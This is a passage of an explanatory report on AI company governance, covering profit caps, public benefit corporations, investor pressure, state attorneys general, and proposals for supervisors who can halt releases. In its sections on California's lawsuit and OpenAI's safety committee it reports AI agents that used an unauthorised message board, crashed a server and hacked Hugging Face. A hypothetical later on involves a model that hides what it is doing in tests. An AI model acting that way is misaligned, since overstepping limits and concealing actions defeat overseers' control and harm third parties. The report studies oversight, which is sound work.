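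The result also depends on Weiss's safety feature being a gamble. Many safety measures work more like insurance, with a small, certain cost that prevents a rare disaster. Suppose that without the feature, the startup has a 90% chance of selling for $110 million and a 10% chance of having an accident and selling for $10 million. With the feature, it will certainly sell for $98 million. The average price without the feature is $100 million, so an uncapped owner of half the startup expects to lose $1 million by adding it and will oppose it. If his proceeds are capped at $50 million, he expects $45.5 million without the feature and $49 million with it, so he will support it.

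A profit cap near an owner's expected payout makes the owner less willing to take financial risks, which helps safety when the safer choice is also the less financially risky one. That seems likely for measures that prevent accidents, but less likely for expensive research that might make a product safer and more valuable but might produce nothing.

### Investors who profit in other ways

A cap on profit from shares has little effect on an investor who makes money some other way. Weiss cites a 2021 survey of 79 corporate venture units, the arms of large companies that invest in startups. Only 11% put financial aims ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to a startup's technology. The survey covered corporate investors in general, but they are especially important in AI. Deals that included them accounted for almost 90% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023.

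Suppose a cloud company's shares in an AI startup have already reached their profit cap, and a new model would bring the cloud company $2 billion of extra sales at a 30% profit margin. The cloud company would gain $600 million from the release even though its shares would pay nothing more, so it would still have a good reason to object to a delay.

Large technology companies have also benefited from startups without waiting for their shares to pay off, by hiring a startup's employees and licensing its technology. The startup then uses the licensing fees to repay its investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly made deals of this kind with Adept, Character.AI and Inflection in 2024.

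A cap on a company's shares doesn't limit what individuals can earn from their outside interests. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion energy startup Helion and the forum site Reddit. Even if such a deal is fair to OpenAI, it gives him a way to profit from OpenAI's growth.

Caps may also drive away the investors they would affect most. If a venture fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups, one startup must return 20 times its investment to repay the whole fund by itself. A startup that caps returns at 10 times can repay only half the fund. Funds that rely on rare successes may therefore invest elsewhere, leaving the startup more dependent on technology companies that care less about the cap.

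### What a public benefit corporation protects

Shareholders might sue directors chosen by a steward if those directors give up profit. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors can consider the interests of employees, customers or the public "only instrumentally", as a way to increase shareholders' long-term wealth, according to a court decision quoted in Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't face that restriction.

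Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors meet their duty to balance profit against the public good if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

This protects a director who delays a dangerous model to avoid harming the public, but it may equally protect one who weighs the same danger and releases the model because the company needs the revenue.

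Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the stake needed to sue from about $30 billion to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares, at the offer price. A few wealthy people worried about safety could afford that, but so could investors who thought Anthropic was too cautious. The protection for directors would probably defeat most lawsuits from either group.

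A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit. This is a weak check, because the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider verify it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe shareholders in a change of control, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. MPower was short of cash, and two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its shares offered a rescue loan. In return, they could convert MPower's debts to them into shares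 at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in the last funding round. Converting would raise their stake to about 85%. They also gained the right to choose a majority of the board and to veto mergers, new borrowing, and the hiring and firing of managers.

Other shareholders sued, saying the directors who approved the loan had not looked hard enough for a better offer. When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control of it, they must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule doesn't apply to a PBC and dismissed the case. It left open whether judges might examine such deals more closely in future.

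The ruling should help a steward's directors turn down a careless buyer who offers the most money. But MPower's directors had strong legal protection against their shareholders and still gave lenders control because the company needed cash. The court didn't decide whether the deal was good for students, since the shareholders had complained only about the price.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require a supermajority of shareholders to approve this, but dropped the requirement in 2020. A steward who relies on PBC status may therefore need a stricter rule in the charter, or enough power on the board to block the change.

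### What an LLC allows, and why startups avoid both forms

The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can rewrite its managers' duties, so they can require managers to put safety ahead of profit. This is a much clearer instruction than to balance the two. OpenAI's for-profit company, an LLC until 2025, was legally required to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

Few startups choose to be LLCs; Weiss cites an estimate of about 6% of American startups between late 2013 and 2020. For tax purposes, an LLC's profits normally pass directly to its owners, which can create extra tax paperwork for the pension funds and endowments behind venture firms. Owners can also lose a tax break on shares in small companies. An LLC can choose to pay tax like a corporation, but Weiss thinks a busy investor might see the legal form and move on before learning this. An LLC would also probably have to become a corporation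 before listing on a stock exchange.

PBCs are more familiar to investors because most ordinary corporate law applies to them, but they have also been rare. A 2021 study by Dorff and colleagues, which Weiss cites, counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. Venture firms made about 50,000 investments over the same period, so PBCs received at most about 1.4% of them. Weiss attributes their rarity mostly to uncertainty about how courts would treat PBC directors, which the MPower ruling has partly reduced.

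The count stops before Anthropic's founding, so it can't show whether being a PBC deters AI investors now. Anthropic has raised huge sums as a PBC, so the form needn't prevent a famous company from raising money. That may be partly because investors don't expect the form to make much difference. According to Chicago Booth Review, Chan Loui replied "It's good PR" when the podcast's hosts asked her what a PBC's public purpose means in practice.

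### Whether an ordinary corporation would do

Weiss thinks startups can protect cautious directors almost as well without a special legal form. Unsafe AI can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and investigations, so directors of an ordinary corporation can usually defend caution as good for long-term profits. If shareholders sue, judges rarely second-guess directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. The shareholders would have to prove bad faith or show that the decision was completely irrational. Venture firms are also reluctant to criticise founders in public, and they avoid suing them because other founders might then refuse their money.

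This argument is convincing for most decisions, but it is weaker when caution costs shareholders money. In the earlier example of the $100 billion company, refusing the dangerous release cost shareholders an expected $2 billion. A director of an ordinary corporation could probably refuse it with little legal risk if she gave a plausible business reason, but she would be more vulnerable if she admitted that she was putting the public first. Some scholars think the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is practically unenforceable except against directors who admit to ignoring it.

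A public benefit corporation lets a steward be honest about her reasons for refusing to do something. This would be useful if she wanted her refusal to serve as a warning to officials and rival companies, since they would learn much less from one that looked like an ordinary commercial decision.

Venture firms' reluctance to sue founders also offers less protection once a company goes public. Public shareholders don't need founders to invite them into future deals, so they have less reason to avoid suing.

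Weiss also thinks a steward could restrain careless directors in an ordinary corporation. The charter could give the steward a veto over certain decisions. Delaware law now expressly allows a corporation to sign a contract that requires someone else's consent before it takes particular actions, and such a contract could cover the release of a powerful model. Other shareholders might argue that directors breached their duties by signing it, but that argument should be harder to make in a PBC, whose directors can protect the public for its own sake.

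### Terms that weaken investors' threats

Changing directors' duties does not supply a company with an investor or data centre it lacks. Other arrangements address the pressures on a steward more directly, though some are currently used for purposes that have little to do with safety.

| Arrangement | Who has used or proposed it | Pressure it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Covenants not to sue | Startups use them for company sales; Weiss considers extending them to safety | Shareholder lawsuits |
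| Non-voting shares | Anthropic, for large business partners | Shareholder votes |
| Long-term capital | OpenAI sought it through donations; Anthropic raised it through its listing | Threats to withhold the next round of funding |
| Debt tied to a social mission | Legal scholars | Shareholders' demands for profit, and the need to pay people in shares |
| Several cloud suppliers | OpenAI | A supplier's threat to cut off computing power |
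| Limits on what staff can earn from shares | OpenAI, through its profit caps | Employees' financial interest in a quick release |

In a covenant not to sue, a shareholder promises in advance not to bring a certain kind of claim. Startups often ask investors for this promise so that the investors can't later challenge the sale of the company. Weiss suggests that a startup could also ask new investors to waive claims about its safety decisions.

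Delaware courts enforce covenants not to sue only if they are reasonable and written narrowly for a specific transaction. A promise never to sue over any future safety decision might therefore fail. A covenant also can't protect a director who intentionally breaches her duty, so it wouldn't help a director of an ordinary corporation who deliberately gave up profit for safety. An investor who has promised not to sue can still refuse to provide more money.

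Non-voting shares stop an investor from electing directors or voting to change the charter, but they don't make it any easier for the company to replace the investor's money or computers. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff helped persuade the directors to take Altman back. Non-voting shares also give more power to the shareholders who can still vote, who at Anthropic are mainly the founders.

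Long-term capital would do more to protect a steward from threats, as long as funders couldn't easily withdraw it. OpenAI's early supporters committed $1 billion in 2015, but the donations eventually came to only about $130 million, so a steward would need a binding contract. The contract's conditions matter too. SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI but could have reduced this to $20 billion if the company hadn't restructured, according to eWeek. This made it expensive for the nonprofit to keep the old structure.

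Investors also want a larger share of a company when they can't withdraw their money. Suppose a startup needs $20 million now and another $80 million next year. It has a 50% chance of failing after the first year and a 50% chance of becoming worth $400 million. An investor who can stop after the first year will spend $60 million on average and needs 30% of the shares to break even. An investor who must pay the full $100 million whatever happens needs 50%.

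A steward could reduce this drawback by letting the investor withdraw if the product fails technical tests that both sides agreed on in advance. The investor could then leave if the product didn't work, but not merely because the startup had postponed a release. The tests would need to be specific enough that the investor couldn't use a disagreement about them as an excuse to leave.

Selling shares to the public provides money without this condition. If Anthropic's shareholders dislike a decision, they can sell their shares to someone else, but Anthropic keeps the money it raised. This protection lasts only until the company needs more money. OpenAI's nonprofit could sell some of its shares and give the money to the company after an investor left, but the share price might fall just when it needed to sell.

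### Debt that rewards a company for keeping its mission

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses two kinds of debt that scholars have proposed for companies with a social mission. A company doesn't have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

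Both could raise cash to pay employees and suppliers, who would then need fewer shares. They would also make shareholders pay for weakening the mission, but this deters shareholders only if the payment exceeds what they expect to gain. If they expect to gain $2 billion from a dangerous release, repaying a $1 billion bond would still leave them $1 billion better off, while repaying a $3 billion bond would make the release unprofitable.

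The main obstacle is finding lenders who will accept low returns, or no repayment, for the sake of AI safety. There may be enough to fund a small startup, but probably not a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Someone would also have to decide whether the company had met its goals, and billions of dollars could depend on that decision.

### Several suppliers and safer pay for staff

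Using several cloud suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to stop a company's work. A startup that gets 80% of its computing power from one supplier would lose only a quarter if it instead divided its work equally among four and one withdrew. It might then be able to delay a new model and keep its existing products running while it looked for a replacement.

OpenAI has spread its contracts more widely since its 2025 deal with Microsoft. But adding suppliers doesn't free a steward from pressure to release models sooner, because every cloud company benefits when customers start using a new model earlier. Long contracts with several suppliers can also leave a startup with huge bills, and its steward may then worry more about losing revenue than about losing a data centre.

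For employees, the simplest solution is to pay them less in shares and more in cash, but a startup may not have enough cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests tying their share awards to safety. Many companies already promise executives a number of shares that varies with performance over three years. An AI company could give its staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

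This might make employees more willing to support a steward who delays a release, but only if they trust the measurements. A board under commercial pressure could choose easy goals, so the chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust should judge the results. That would give trustees a power they could use without replacing any directors. It could also give employees a reason to hide accidents from the trustees, because they might lose shares if they reported one.

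The timing of share awards is harder to fix. An employee can collect her shares after three years, but a danger in her work might not appear for ten. If the company makes her wait ten years, she may take a job elsewhere.

Some people will accept less money for work they believe in. Chan Loui recounts that when OpenAI was starting as a nonprofit, Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers for much less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But that was a tiny group, and OpenAI had no shares to offer at the time. Thousands of employees who already own valuable shares may be much less willing to give them up.

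## Outside enforcement and information for stewards

A steward needs a source of information that management doesn't control, because better funding terms don't show whether a model is dangerous. It also needs someone outside the company who can enforce its rights, because those terms are little help if management ignores its decision. The attorneys general of two states act as outside enforcers for OpenAI's steward, but efforts to provide better information are still mostly pledges and proposals.

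### The attorneys general and OpenAI

A charity's beneficiaries can rarely sue it themselves, so state attorneys general act for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, which covers OpenAI even though it is a Delaware corporation.

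In October 2025 Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring if it met certain conditions. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the deal. Most of her conditions protect the OpenAI Foundation's own powers, such as appointing the company's directors and stopping a release. She also gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

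Bonta got a more detailed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI must give him at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of the special shares that let the Foundation appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine these plans at the Foundation's expense. Senior company executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than the law requires of an ordinary PBC.

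The memorandum binds OpenAI until both sides agree in writing to end it, and disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court. It sets no fines, so Bonta would have to ask a judge to make OpenAI comply. He also cannot veto the plans OpenAI must tell him about. If he disliked a change of control, he would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation to drop it or prepare a lawsuit.

Bonta's agreement also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI hadn't, he might have grounds to challenge the restructuring itself, but reversing it would be extremely hard after investors had put in billions of dollars on the new terms.

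An attorney general who supervises a charity has no more power over the charity's company than the charity itself has. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if OpenAI's nonprofit board had too little authority, the officials overseeing it would too. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that these officials could still step in if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if its Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

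The Foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the Foundation's directors favour speed.

### Whether officials will use these powers

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who have studied businesses under nonprofit control, found that oversight by attorneys general is often weak. California may be an exception. It has an active charities bureau and may have more standing than Delaware to look into OpenAI's daily operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025).

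But California also gains from OpenAI's growth. The memorandum's first term concerns keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment alongside safety. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who threatens OpenAI therefore faces a milder form of the pressure that investors put on stewards.

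Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that by September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not yet named a second director who sat only on its own board, which it had to do by the end of October. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both its own board and the company's. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which may give them a conflict of interest. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

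EyesOnOpenAI, which LAist describes as a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, argued instead that OpenAI should hand its charitable assets to a separate nonprofit, as Blue Cross of California did in the 1990s when it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition has since asked Bonta to review, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the company is keeping to the memorandum.

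### California's lawsuit

Bonta's strongest action so far followed the July attack on Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

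The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. OpenAI had told the department that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering the department's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

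OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, the total would be about $85 million. Even the larger sum would be small for OpenAI, so a court order could matter far more than the penalties.

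The case is weak evidence about whether charity supervision works, because Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, could also apply to a company without a steward. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has no agreement with the Foundation to enforce, but he has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless it has outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

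The suit also makes the steward a defendant. This could push the Foundation's directors to supervise the company more closely, but it could equally push them to share lawyers and a defence with the managers they are supposed to supervise.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's purpose

Anthropic's trust was never a charity under this kind of supervision. Bonta could bring a nuisance claim against Anthropic if its models endangered the public, but he has no memorandum or regular meetings with the trustees. If they neglected their duties, he would probably find out only after something had gone wrong.

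Most of the people who can sue are shareholders. Large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but smaller ones can sue only the company's directors. A suit against the directors doesn't hold the trustees accountable for choosing them badly or failing to replace them.

Tyler Whitmer, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, objected in *Emergency pod* to a plan that he thought would shift enforcement from attorneys general to "shareholders who may or may not have any power". Anthropic started with roughly the same arrangement, leaving enforcement to people who may profit from a risky release.

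But outside enforcement isn't always good for the public. An election can bring in an attorney general who cares more about jobs or a political dispute than about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's trustees don't face that problem, but they also have no official who could take their side against the founders.

### What OpenAI's safety committee gets to know

Enforcers can protect a steward's power to refuse a release, but the steward has to know when to use it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power at least mildly. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified during Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for more data had delayed a model many other times, and he reported no pushback.

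This is the best public evidence that a steward at either company has slowed a release. But we don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so we can't tell whether the committee would have prevailed if management had resisted.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a different problem, because it happened during testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, shortly before the attack. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about any of this beforehand.

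Kolter's right to information covers only what the company's directors receive, so a warning that stays within an engineering team may not reach him.

The memorandum offers a way around this by requiring the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The committee could ask for several full-time researchers, who would examine incident reports directly. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive.

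Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would give and receive the order to hand over the staff. That should make the request easy to grant and a failure to ask harder to excuse.

### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could see test results while engineers were still arguing about them, rather than waiting for a report that management had edited.

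But they would have no power to stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* compares the pledges with bank supervision, which Anthropic had cited as its model. A bank supervisor's pay doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product. As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no AI developer that had named an outsider who could stop its work.

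The pledges, as described, also don't give stewards a right to see the evaluators' findings. This would be easy to fix. Anthropic's trustees could ask for the same reports management receives, and OpenAI's committee could meet the evaluators without managers present.

OpenAI's written policies show why a pledge may not be enough. Its Preparedness Framework, which the company can revise, provides for outside tests of its models. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with state and European rules, which says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. SB 53, California's AI safety law, backs only this weaker promise. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can be penalized under the law for breaking the narrower framework.

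An Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from 2028. A company can't cancel these audits when they become inconvenient, so they are more dependable than a pledge. They are less suited to a dispute about next week's release, because an auditor usually examines what a company has already done. Kolter should see any audit that goes to the company's directors, but Anthropic's trustees aren't directors and would need their own right to see it.

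The accord that the heads of several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. Brockman signed for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. The committee would answer to the company's board, so the accord would help a steward directly only if the steward sat on the committee or chose its members. At Anthropic, the trust already chose the two directors on the existing safety committee.

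Employees may alert stewards faster than auditors do, since they see problems first. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they relied on a secret memo that Sutskever hadn't fully checked. A regular channel for employees' concerns would let a steward investigate early, before having to choose between staying silent and dismissing an executive.

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to let employees raise safety concerns anonymously, and to share those reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors receive the reports because they sit on both boards. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trustees receive them, but the trustees don't. A quarterly summary may also come too late, and staff might be reluctant to write down something the chief executive will read. California's Department of Justice also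 invites people to report AI security incidents, but those reports go to the attorney general rather than the steward.

| Mechanism | Who can act, and when | What they can do | Does it bind? | Does the steward hear directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | The attorney general, if OpenAI breaks its terms | Ask a court to enforce them | Yes | It mainly informs the attorney general |
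| Delaware's conditions | The attorney general, if OpenAI breaks them | Go to court | Yes, as conditions of her decision not to object | They give Kolter directors' safety information |
| Anthropic's trust agreement | Shareholders with a large enough stake, if trustees break it | Sue | Yes | It governs the trustees |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access, whenever they see a problem | Ask questions and warn | No, it is a pledge | No such right in the pledges |
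| Illinois audits | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Report findings | Yes | It depends who gets the report |
| White House accord | An auditor and a board committee | Review internal controls | No | Only through the company's board |
| SB 53's reporting channel | Employees, when they have a safety concern | Report it anonymously | Yes | At OpenAI, mostly; at Anthropic, no |

### A compulsory safety committee

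Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board safety committee at every AI startup. They present it as a remedy for the conflicts that the structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI created, not as a way to support those structures. They also ask whether startups that write a public mission into their governance neglect ordinary good governance. OpenAI's board was told little before 2023, which seems to support that worry.

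The committee would help a steward mainly where the steward elects directors and can put them on it, because its members would still owe their seats to whoever elects the board. It would give those directors a legally protected place to ask questions.

### A supervisor who can stop a release

As a much smaller first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to answer publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. A company should answer with a named person, a date and a number that others can verify, and an occasion when somebody used or tested the power to stop a system. If nobody ever has, the company should say so.

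The first of three proposed measures is to record each important decision in writing before the company acts. The record would list who made the decision, who objected and why, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary, while an outside supervisor would see everything, including the objectors' names. A steward with access to the record could find out that a researcher had opposed a release even if management hadn't mentioned it.

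The second measure is a supervisor inside each developer who can halt any action on a short, published list. The list could include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A common fund would pay the supervisors, so no company could punish its supervisor by withholding pay. Concerns would go first to a senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

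Their third measure is for companies to publish how long they took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap would be a warning that unanswered questions about one model were accumulating while the company trained the next. They point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May but understood its significance only in July.

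A company could begin publishing this information on its own. The supervisor's power to stop work would need a contract, and it would need a law if it were to last. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed fifty older safeguards, from referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This pattern is encouraging but may be misleading, because a review of safeguards is less likely to include small rules that led nowhere.

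They also acknowledge that a body may have a power and not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. A steward might fail in the same way by not using its right to dismiss a chief executive.

Their escalation path does not include a steward. A steward such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees could be added between the company's board and the independent body, so that it would hear of a dispute before an outsider had to settle it.

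### One disputed release

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in two weeks. An internal test suggests that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. Management thinks the test is flawed, and an investor says it will hold back its next payment if the release is delayed. The steward believes there is a 30% chance that the model is harmful.

As in the ten-product example, a good model is worth 10 to society and a harmful one −30. Releasing the model now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the steward should refuse, even though the model is probably good.

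An embedded evaluator could improve on this. If its review gives the right answer 90% of the time, the steward can choose to release the model only if the evaluator clears it. The expected value is then 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 30 = 5.4. This also helps the investor, because the model now has a 66% chance of release instead of none. But if the evaluator reports only to management, the steward has the same doubt as before and must take management's word for the result.

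The steward might hear about the test only through an employee's report. An audit probably wouldn't settle the question within two weeks, but earlier audits could show whether management had a habit of dismissing tests that turned out to be right. A decision record would require management to explain in writing why it thought this test was flawed.

None of this removes the investor's threat. If the review needs another month, the steward still has to ask whether the company can survive without the payment.

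At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could order the delay, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety. The committee can tell the investor that it isn't free to trade safety for money. The commitment is public, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. It still leaves room for an investor to argue that the company's collapse would itself damage the mission. OpenAI's executives made that argument to the board in 2023.

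Bonta wouldn't necessarily hear about this dispute in time, because a release isn't on the list of events that require 21 days' notice. He could still influence it if the investor expected him to act afterwards. In the earlier bargaining example, the investor's shares were worth $60 million after an immediate release and $50 million if the company added a safety feature first. Suppose an immediate release carries a 20% chance that a court halts the product and the shares fall to $5 million. The shares would then be worth $49 million on average after an immediate release, so the investor would prefer the safety feature and have no reason to make the threat.

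That works only if investors think officials will act quickly and win. If the chance of a court order is 10%, the immediate release is worth $54.5 million, and the investor will keep pressing.

At Anthropic, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elected, without a charity regulator to support them. General laws against dangerous conduct could still worry the investor. The trustees could cite the White House accord but could not enforce it. On the committee that Fan and Nguyen propose, the directors elected by the trustees could demand the test results, and if they held most of its seats, the committee could recommend a delay. The full board would still decide unless the law gave the committee its own power to stop a release.

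The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* would change the dispute most, because it could hold back the model even if the steward gave in. The investor doesn't pay the supervisor, so it couldn't lift the hold by cutting off the company's money. The supervisor might misjudge the model and delay a good product. But if rival developers had signed the same contract, their supervisors could hold back an equally dangerous model, and the investor would gain less by moving its money to a rival.
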